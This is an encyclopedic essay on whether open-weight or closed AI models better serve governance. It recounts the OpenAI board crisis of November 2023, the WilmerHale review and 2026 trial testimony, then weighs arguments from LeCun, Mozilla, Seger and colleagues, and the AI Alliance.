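# Open release or closed developers: which better serves the governance of advanced AI, as argued since the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

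## Open and closed models, and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A company that builds an advanced AI model can publish it for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. People have long disagreed about which option makes such models easier to govern, since the choice largely determines who can inspect a model, who can alter it and whether anyone can withdraw it. The dispute intensified in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days.

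### From closed models to open source

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text from books, websites and computer code, has it guess the next fragment of each passage, and adjusts the weights after each batch of guesses to make the right answers slightly more likely. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Running the finished model takes far less computing power. Anyone with a copy of the file and a suitable computer can do it, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been shared.

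Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller set of examples, that changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests, such as for help making a poison. A hospital might use it to get better summaries of patient notes. But someone who has the weights can also use it to remove the refusals, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training, so how well a developer's safeguards work depends a good deal on who has the weights.

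With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer. The standard example from 2023 is GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Customers reached it through ChatGPT or a programming interface, which let their software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI could log requests, refuse some, suspend an account or retire the model. OpenAI published a technical report with GPT-4's test scores but left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety.

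In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in versions ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, then run the model, fine-tune it and build products on it without further contact with Meta. Meta called the model open source, but critics disputed the label because the licence carried conditions and Meta did not release the training data. "Open-weight" is therefore the more exact term.

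Open-source AI in the strict sense requires more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer supply the weights, the code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama 2 does not meet this definition, but Pythia does. The nonprofit group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of small research models, in 2023 along with its data and code.

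A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time, regardless of who holds its weights. In 2023 GPT-4 was a frontier model but Llama 2 was not, and Meta's own researchers reported a large gap between the two. So in November 2023 a handful of companies held the weights of every frontier model, and the internal checks on those companies were of some public importance.

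OpenAI did not set out to be a closed developer. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to "seek to open source technology for the public when applicable", as *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) notes. The paper, by three specialists in nonprofit law, is also the clearest guide to the unusual legal structure that made the crisis possible.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

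OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Altman and Elon Musk, gathered pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million by its own count, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit company beneath it to raise the billions it expected to spend on computing. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. A cap that high would limit returns only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which was the case its founders had in mind. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

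The nonprofit controlled the rest of OpenAI through a small management company that it owned. Aprill and colleagues show that this company was the general partner, with the power to run things, in the partnership where early investors and staff held their stakes, and that it also managed the operating company below. Microsoft held 49 percent of that operating company. Investors signed papers that put the mission ahead of their returns, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

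Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the nonprofit's board. Confino (2023), writing in Fortune during the crisis, quoted OpenAI's statement that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in another's interest, and the directors did not owe theirs to investors. A majority of directors could add or remove members. The Economist explained that the board also decided whether and when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

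Six people sat on the board when the crisis began. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had eight members in 2019, and the investor Reid Hoffman left it in March 2023. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argues that his departure helped tilt the balance away from corporate interests. With six members, a majority was four, so the three independent directors could not remove anyone unless one of the insiders joined them.

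### The five days

Sutskever joined them. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman would step down as chief executive and leave the board. OpenAI (2023) stated that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president, reporting to Murati. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures, including that of the director of research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did.

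Over the weekend, people at the company gave explanations that were hard to reconcile. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity, and some employees took him to mean that the company was moving too fast. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial or safety practices. The following Monday, Platformer judged that these statements all but exonerated Altman, since the directors stayed silent.

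Negotiations over Altman's return continued through the weekend and failed. On Sunday evening the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research laboratory to lead, with jobs for any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them.

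That offer gave weight to the letter that circulated on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. By mid-afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff, estimated in the press that day at just over 700, had signed. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an online summary of later trial coverage, puts the number of signatories at over 750, which suggests that the workforce was somewhat larger than the press estimated. Sutskever, who had apologised that morning for his part in the dismissal, also signed.

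Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). Altman announced his formal return on 29 November (Metz, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO just two weeks after*, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. D'Angelo kept his seat, while the other remaining directors, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, left the board. Murati went back to her old job and Brockman returned. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Altman wrote to staff that the company had not lost a single employee, in a message that OpenAI published the same day.

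The directors used a power they clearly held by law, and most of them lost their board seats for it within a week.

### What WilmerHale found

The new board promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers, who had played no part in the dismissal, oversaw it and retained the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. A summary came out on 8 March 2024 (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*), but OpenAI did not release the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*).

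According to OpenAI's published summary of WilmerHale's review, a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman led to his dismissal. The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that their statement of 17 November accurately explained their reasons. It also found that they had acted in haste, without warning important parties, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. In the firm's view, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

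These conclusions call for caution because they are the lawyers' findings as a committee of the new board relayed them, and the board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat the same day. Still, the summary is less of a vindication than that week's headlines suggested. It confirms that the directors acted for the reason they gave, but it gives no definite answer on whether Altman had misled them. Toner and McCauley did not regard that question as settled. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) carried a joint statement in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

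### What witnesses said under oath

Little more came out officially for two years, until a lawsuit put most of the main figures under oath. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, arguing that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit towards profit, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion paid to the nonprofit and Altman removed. He also wanted the court to undo a restructuring that OpenAI had completed in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in that restructuring, meaning its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

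The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* noted that Musk's lawyers used Altman's dismissal to attack his credibility. The dismissal was not the legal issue. The following account relies on journalists' courtroom reports of sworn testimony. No judge or jury ruled on whether the testimony was true, and several of the witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati have both founded competing AI companies, and Sutskever valued his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the crisis.

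The accounts agree on how the dismissal began. Toner testified that it started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever said that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". At the board's request, he wrote up his evidence in a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He spent about a year collecting the material, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026), or months, according to the CNN account reproduced in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

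The directors' main complaint was that they could not find out what was going on. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's recorded testimony that the dismissal had "no one single cause" and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior". She listed concerns about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. A fuller version of her answer, in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, adds the concerns that two of his senior managers had brought to the board and what she called his manipulation of its processes. Her best-known example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She told the court that she had learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to a board that was "not being very informed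 about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until 2023, supported her on this point, saying that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that the launch went ahead without the directors being told. Her evidence needs to be discounted somewhat because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. McCauley's testimony was similar to Toner's. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. She had thought the nonprofit structure promising when she joined in 2018, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she had come to doubt what Altman told her. She also said that others at the company had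 begun to copy him. Atkins (2026) took the headline *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* from that part of the recording.

Murati made the most specific charge. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal panel, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she then made sure the model went through the review. By her account, then, the model was reviewed because a second executive checked. The next day, Musk's lawyer put a stronger version to an expert witness, asking him to assume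 that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, with no safety review. The expert answered on that assumption but did not vouch for it.

Murati's testimony does not clearly support either side. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and accused him of "creating chaos". But she said her criticism was entirely about management and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. In 2023 she had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, and she thought they had not followed a trustworthy process. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Field (2026), who covered her deposition for The Verge, thought the documents she produced mostly made her own story less clear. They show her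 in touch with Altman about his possible return while she privately supported his removal.

Fear of collapse also explains Sutskever's change of mind, by his own account. He decided to back Altman's return after Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff and most of them had threatened to leave. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the court, as quoted in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). He did not withdraw the substance of his memo, and still maintained that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He also confirmed that the remaining directors had met that weekend with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership. Sutskever said he had been "not excited"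 about the idea.

Microsoft's role remains in dispute. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said he had wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary. Musk's lawyers called Nadella instrumental in both the reinstatement and the choice of the new directors.

Altman testified on 12 May and rejected his former colleagues' account of him. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He said he felt bad about misunderstandings, and called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal". He described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations. He said he had gone back because he cared about the mission and the people, and did not think he would have another chance to build a laboratory like it. Musk's lawyer then questioned him about his conditions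 for returning. These included removing the old board and giving Nadella a say in vetting the new one, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

Four people who had worked closely with Altman, including two of his senior executives, swore that he had been untruthful or had withheld information from those who needed it. Altman swore that he had never meant to deceive anyone. The agreement among the four is hard to dismiss, but they were not fully independent, because Sutskever and Murati had supplied much of the material on which Toner and McCauley acted.

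### The story of a secret breakthrough

In one popular account, the directors fired Altman because OpenAI's researchers had made an alarming discovery. Press reports in the week of the crisis linked the dismissal to a research project called Q*, and Sutskever's remark to the staff about AGI seemed to support this account.

The evidence is against the claim that a safety concern prompted Altman's dismissal. Lightcap and Shear both denied a safety cause within two days of it. On 29 November 2023 Toner wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that a wish to slow OpenAI's work had motivated it. WilmerHale ruled out product safety and the pace of development as causes. Under oath, Toner again said there had been no single cause, and Sutskever said he had considered the step for at least a year, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden reaction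 to something found that autumn.

Safety still played a part in the affair, which was more than a personal quarrel. Murati's example concerned a safety review. McCauley was worried about weak oversight at a time when, as she put it, the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Aprill and colleagues point to an earlier conflict over a paper Toner had co-written, which described how the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to rush or bypass their own safety checks. The directors had concluded that they could not trust what the chief executive told them, and they relied on him for information about safety, among other things. They were not reacting to a particular dangerous model. On this reading, WilmerHale's finding and the testimony are compatible.

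### The verdict

The jury of nine deliberated for about two hours on 18 May 2026 and found unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

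The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, whether Altman had misled his directors, or whether they had been right to dismiss him. A ruling on the merits might well have left the last two questions open, since Musk's case rested on promises about the company's nonprofit form. The judge had deliberately kept the wider subject out, telling the lawyers before the jury came in, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," as quoted by Wang. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would take the case to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

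## The arguments after the crisis, for open release and for closed developers

Both sides had set out their positions before the dismissal. On 29 October 2023, nearly three weeks earlier, Yann LeCun accused the heads of the leading closed companies of seeking regulation to shut out competitors. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had since begun to warn that advanced AI might be catastrophic. LeCun called that idea preposterous.

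### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In a post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In the classic case, established firms ask for requirements that they can afford and newcomers cannot. LeCun thought the warnings from Hinton and Bengio gave "ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, though he did not accuse the two of lobbying.

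Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, feared that if regulation killed off open-source AI, a few companies from China and the American West Coast would control the systems through which people get their information. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he accepted regulation of products but not of research and development. He also called it "incredibly arrogant" for closed companies to suggest that only they could build AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

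The charge of capture is hard to test, because a company that sincerely feared its own product would ask for much the same rules as one that wanted to keep rivals out. The companies' later conduct is mixed evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes that companies spent 2023 saying they favoured regulation, then changed their position as political power shifted. This looks more like opportunism than conviction. But a company that needed regulation to exclude its rivals would have kept asking for it, and some did. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed a federally overseen body to test models before release and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, in the same month that Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open weights. The suspicion of capture also persisted, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain*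 (2026) pointed out that the largest developers already have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made a milder case for openness in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which came out around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and drew 1,821 signatures. The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-prepared developers can deploy them badly, but argued that proprietary technology has the same problems and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They wanted more independent research, better tools for regulators to monitor large systems, and an easier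 start for new companies.

LeCun signed, as did founders of Mistral AI and Hugging Face, two companies whose business depends on open models. Critics of the technology industry, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, also signed, as did ministers from France and Taiwan. The signatories said they disagreed about how to release open models. Mozilla also wanted binding rules, so support for openness in 2023 did not imply opposition to regulation.

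### The case for keeping weights closed

OpenAI's founders had promised openness, but by March 2023 its chief scientist, Sutskever, thought that was a mistake. "We were wrong," he told The Verge in an interview that Boucher quotes, saying it made no sense to open-source AGI if it was going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent". Altman worried that month about competitors who would not apply the safety limits that OpenAI did, Fortune (2023) reported. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe…’*, reports that Sutskever defended the release of GPT-4 partly by arguing that OpenAI could monitor its customers for forbidden uses. That argument holds only while requests pass through the company's own servers.

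Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that three features of frontier models make them hard to regulate. First, a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer does not find in testing. Users had discovered, for instance, that some models solved problems much better when told to reason step by step. Second, safeguards fail because people keep inventing prompts that get round them. Third, capabilities spread, and because running a model costs so much less than training one, far more people could misuse a frontier model than could build it.

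Anderljung and colleagues called open release in general an important public good, but for frontier models they recommended holding back potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that release was safe. They compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw quiet until the company has had time to fix it.

Their own examples show that restricting access to weights can fail. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted the weights on public websites. Stanford researchers then fine-tuned Llama on text from an OpenAI model and produced a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Even without a leak, other developers commonly matched a newly announced result within one or two years. On this evidence, keeping weights closed mostly delays the spread of a capability, and the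 value of the delay depends on what people do with the time.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the most careful version of the argument, came out in the same month as the crisis. It starts from the strongest precedent for openness, which is ordinary software. Publishing a program's code helps attackers find flaws, but it helps defenders more, because many people can look for the flaws and a fix is usually quick to write and install. Seger and colleagues expected this balance to tip towards attackers as models became more capable. Fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities as well as remove safeguards. Flaws in a model take a lot of research to understand and are seldom simple to fix. When a developer publishes a fixed version, it cannot make anyone switch to it, including the people exploiting the flaw. The image generator Stable Diffusion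 came with a safety filter that users could easily turn off, so for later versions its developer removed inappropriate images from the training data instead.

Seger and colleagues argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. A developer can release a model in stages, widening access as it learns how people use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, which it shared with partner institutions for research during the rollout. A developer can also offer researchers an interface that exposes more of a model's workings than customers see, or let them download the weights after an identity check. But the developer might favour researchers who suit its commercial interests, and even independent researchers can study only what it lets them see. Seger and colleagues therefore suggested that an outside body might decide who gets access.

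The strongest argument for closed developers is that they can correct mistakes. Nobody can fully predict what a new model will do once millions of people use it. A developer that has kept the weights can restrict or withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected, and can publish the weights later if the danger proves small. Once it has published them, it can no longer restrict or withdraw the model. The argument does not require current models to be dangerous. Seger and colleagues expressly did not claim that they were, and thought that a model too risky to release at first might become safe to release later, once society had better defences.

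The case for closed developers depends on someone using the control that the developer has kept. A company may leave a profitable model running after it has learned of a problem. Both papers recognised this, and neither argued for leaving closed companies to govern themselves. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation unlikely to be enough and proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high.

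### The AI Alliance

On 5 December 2023, less than a week after Altman's formal return, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research bodies that favoured open development. Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, linked the launch directly to Altman's dismissal. He called the affair "a drama foretold" in *The future of AI is too important to be decided behind closed doors* (Gil, 2023). He argued that when a technology depends on a few personalities and institutions, something is almost bound to go wrong. He contrasted the Alliance with the "closed-door chaos" at OpenAI and warned of a future in which a few companies with proprietary models held "consolidated control".

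But Gil wrote that he and his partners had been assembling the Alliance for six months, so they began well before anyone outside OpenAI knew of trouble on its board. The dismissal gave them a timely example to support a view they already held.

Axios' *Open source AI fights back* counted more than 50 organisations in the Alliance, including Intel, AMD, Oracle, Sony, NASA, Yale and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not members. The Alliance did not yet have a governing board or technical oversight committee, and it relied on guidance from another organisation, the Partnership on AI, for keeping open models away from malicious users.

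Meta and IBM's AI Alliance had no agreed definition of "open". In *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* (Lazzaro, 2023), Sriram Raghavan, a vice-president at IBM, said a working group would look into degrees of openness. Lazzaro suspected that Meta meant to change the ideals of open source rather than live up to them, and cited researchers who had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Axios that the company's priority was more open research collaboration, whether or not that led to more open models. Joining the Alliance did not commit Meta to releasing any model weights in future.

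Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who also favoured openness, was more cautious than Gil. He wrote *OpenAI's shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us* in Interconnects while OpenAI was still negotiating over Altman's return. He had long objected to what he called the "trust me bro" argument, in which closed companies ask the public to take their word that they are acting safely. He thought even a well-run company that cared about safety would probably miss things if it worked alone. He observed that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had too much to do and did not fully understand the technology they were building.

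Lambert worried that the crisis would weaken this objection by turning it into one about boardroom politics. His worry was reasonable, because a company can replace a quarrelsome board, but new appointments don't remove the blind spots of people who check their own work. Advocates of openness had already begun to present it as the remedy for corporate incompetence, and he warned them that open projects would inevitably suffer from incompetence too. He also expected OpenAI to lose staff and slow down, and concluded that governments need not hurry with safety rules. That argument failed within the week, when the staff stayed.

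### Commercial interests on both sides

Each camp accused the other, with some justification, of presenting its business interests as principle. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the Alliance's launch, carried by The Star, described technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying for rules that favoured them.

The best evidence on the closed side comes from Sutskever, who told Kahn that OpenAI was withholding the details of GPT-4 primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become a reason later, when models could do more harm. Closed access also brings in data from users. One of Sutskever's colleagues explained that OpenAI had used feedback from ChatGPT's users to improve GPT-4, and a company gets much less of this feedback when people run its models on their own machines.

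On the open side, The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a free standard for AI, as Google's Android is for smartphones, and to earn money from other services built on it. Seger and colleagues described how outside developers improve an open model at their own expense, while the company that released it builds the improvements into its products and can hire people who already know its tools. IBM, Intel, AMD and Dell also stood to gain, because they sell services or hardware to organisations that run models for themselves. The Decoder nevertheless thought LeCun was speaking from conviction, since he could have worked for almost anyone and might have started Meta's open strategy himself.

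Given this, OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were good enough for release needs outside confirmation, and so does Meta's judgement that a model is safe to publish. This does not show that either the argument for open release or the argument for closed developers is wrong.

### The argument for openness in four premises

Gil's essay, LeCun's posts and Mozilla's statement each supply parts of one argument. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

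1. A few closed companies control the most capable AI.
2. The internal governance of such a company cannot be relied on.
3. Releasing a model's weights puts its capability beyond any one company's control.
4. Capability that has spread in this way is better governed than capability that a few companies hold.

If all four are true, developers should release the weights of advanced models.

A few companies clearly controlled the most capable AI even before the crisis, which only made the fact more vivid. The journalist Karen Hao, who was writing a book about OpenAI, told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that three board members had been in a position to change the whole direction of AI development. The outcome suggests otherwise, since the staff and Microsoft soon undid the directors' decision. A few people did have control, but they were not quite the people to whom OpenAI's founding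 documents gave it. Hao's broader complaint stands, since almost everyone else in the world had no say.

The crisis bears most directly on whether a company's internal governance can be relied on. People disagree about whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, but the safeguard failed either way. If they were right, a board with full legal authority could not enforce a justified decision. If they were hasty or mistaken, nothing inside the company stopped them from bringing it close to collapse. The testimony of 2026 strengthened the point, because several witnesses described a board that could not find out what the company was doing. However, OpenAI is only one company, with a very unusual structure, and a differently built board might do better.

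Many advocates of closed development also accepted that self-regulation would probably not be enough, so this premise cannot settle the dispute between the two sides. Anderljung and colleagues had made the point four months before the crisis, and Toner and McCauley came to the same view in a 2024 article.

The crisis offers little evidence on the separate question of whether releasing weights puts capability beyond one company's control. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights before November 2023, its customers could have kept using the model even if the company had collapsed, which would have helped them during those five days. But the same six directors would still have decided who ran OpenAI, and OpenAI would still have decided what to train next and whether to publish it.

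Seger and colleagues made a similar distinction. Open release lets many people adapt a model and find new uses for it, but it gives them much less influence over the most advanced research, which takes money, chips and specialists that few organisations have. They put the computing cost of training a new model at $10 million to $100 million and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion in the following years. The premise is therefore true of a model already released but not of its successors.

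Most of the disagreement is about whether AI is better governed when its capabilities are widely spread. LeCun defended wide distribution most fully in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He expected AI assistants to become people's main source of information, and argued that the world needs a variety of them for the same reason that it needs a diverse press. He said that no company on the American West Coast could have written Wikipedia, and that people around the world would help to train AI systems only if they could contribute to an open platform. He also cited a RAND Corporation study as evidence that the models then available did not make it easier to plan a biological weapons attack.

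LeCun allowed that future systems were "a different story", but he thought wide access would speed up progress so much that malicious users would always lag behind. He expected any harmful AI to face better ones, which he compared to the police and the army. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which no one would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons. Asked how that was going, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI was. This answer does little to support his case, because he concedes that spreading a dangerous capability widely can do great harm even where a strong police force exists.

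LeCun and Seger and colleagues agreed that the models of 2023 were not dangerous enough to justify keeping them closed, but they disagreed about later models. LeCun expected open access to help defenders more than attackers, while Seger and colleagues expected it to help attackers more once models were capable enough. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are not evidence for either view.

Seger and colleagues also asked what people mean when they say that openness "democratises" AI. Openness helps most with letting more people develop AI, in part with letting more people use it and with sharing the profits, and least with letting more people help decide how society should govern it. A farmer or a nurse gains no say in those decisions when Meta publishes a set of weights, and the company alone decides whether to publish them. Mozilla's signatories partly answered this objection. They hoped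 that regulators and independent researchers would use open models to hold developers to account, in which case openness would support governance by others but not replace it.

### Other lessons from the crisis

Many commentators concluded that governments should take charge. On the day OpenAI announced the agreement for Altman's return, the London policy institute Chatham House published *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands…* (2023), in which it complained that a "tiny cadre" of executives and investors was in control while public oversight fell behind. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was firmer in an interview for GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, saying that companies had no legitimate claim to decide alone what risks society should accept. The butcher in the title is Altman, because members of Congress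 had sought his advice on regulation. Schaake noted that in one week he had encouraged Congress to regulate and threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union over its AI Act.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked at Twitter before its sale to Elon Musk, argued in The Information that companies serve the public good when it suits their profits. She regarded this as a fact of business rather than a moral failing. Schaake had also signed Mozilla's statement, which is compatible with supporting government oversight because a government can oversee companies whether or not they publish their weights.

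This lesson follows more directly from the crisis than Gil's does. If a company cannot reliably restrain itself, outside enforcement addresses that failure, whereas publishing weights leaves the company's internal checks unchanged. But the lesson assumes that governments can provide that enforcement, and the crisis gave no evidence that they can. Lazzaro reported on 5 December that the EU's negotiators were stuck on how the AI Act should treat models like the one behind ChatGPT. Hao feared that officials relied too heavily on the companies for advice. She said every government body consulted the developers first, and others only if it had time, so the companies' views were the most prominent. Her worry resembles LeCun's charge of capture, but she wanted officials to consult more widely, whereas he wanted them to leave research alone.

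Another group of critics saw the crisis as a problem of market power. Maroussia Lévesque, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called it a wake-up call for governments to stop a few companies from consolidating their power over AI, according to the center's *Boardroom Drama at OpenAI Portends a Looming AI Monoculture*. In *The real story of the OpenAI debacle*, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also focused on the technology giants that control critical parts of the AI industry. Her main example was Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's leaders and staff. This reading fits the events well, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and could offer jobs to its entire workforce, while the directors had no comparable leverage.

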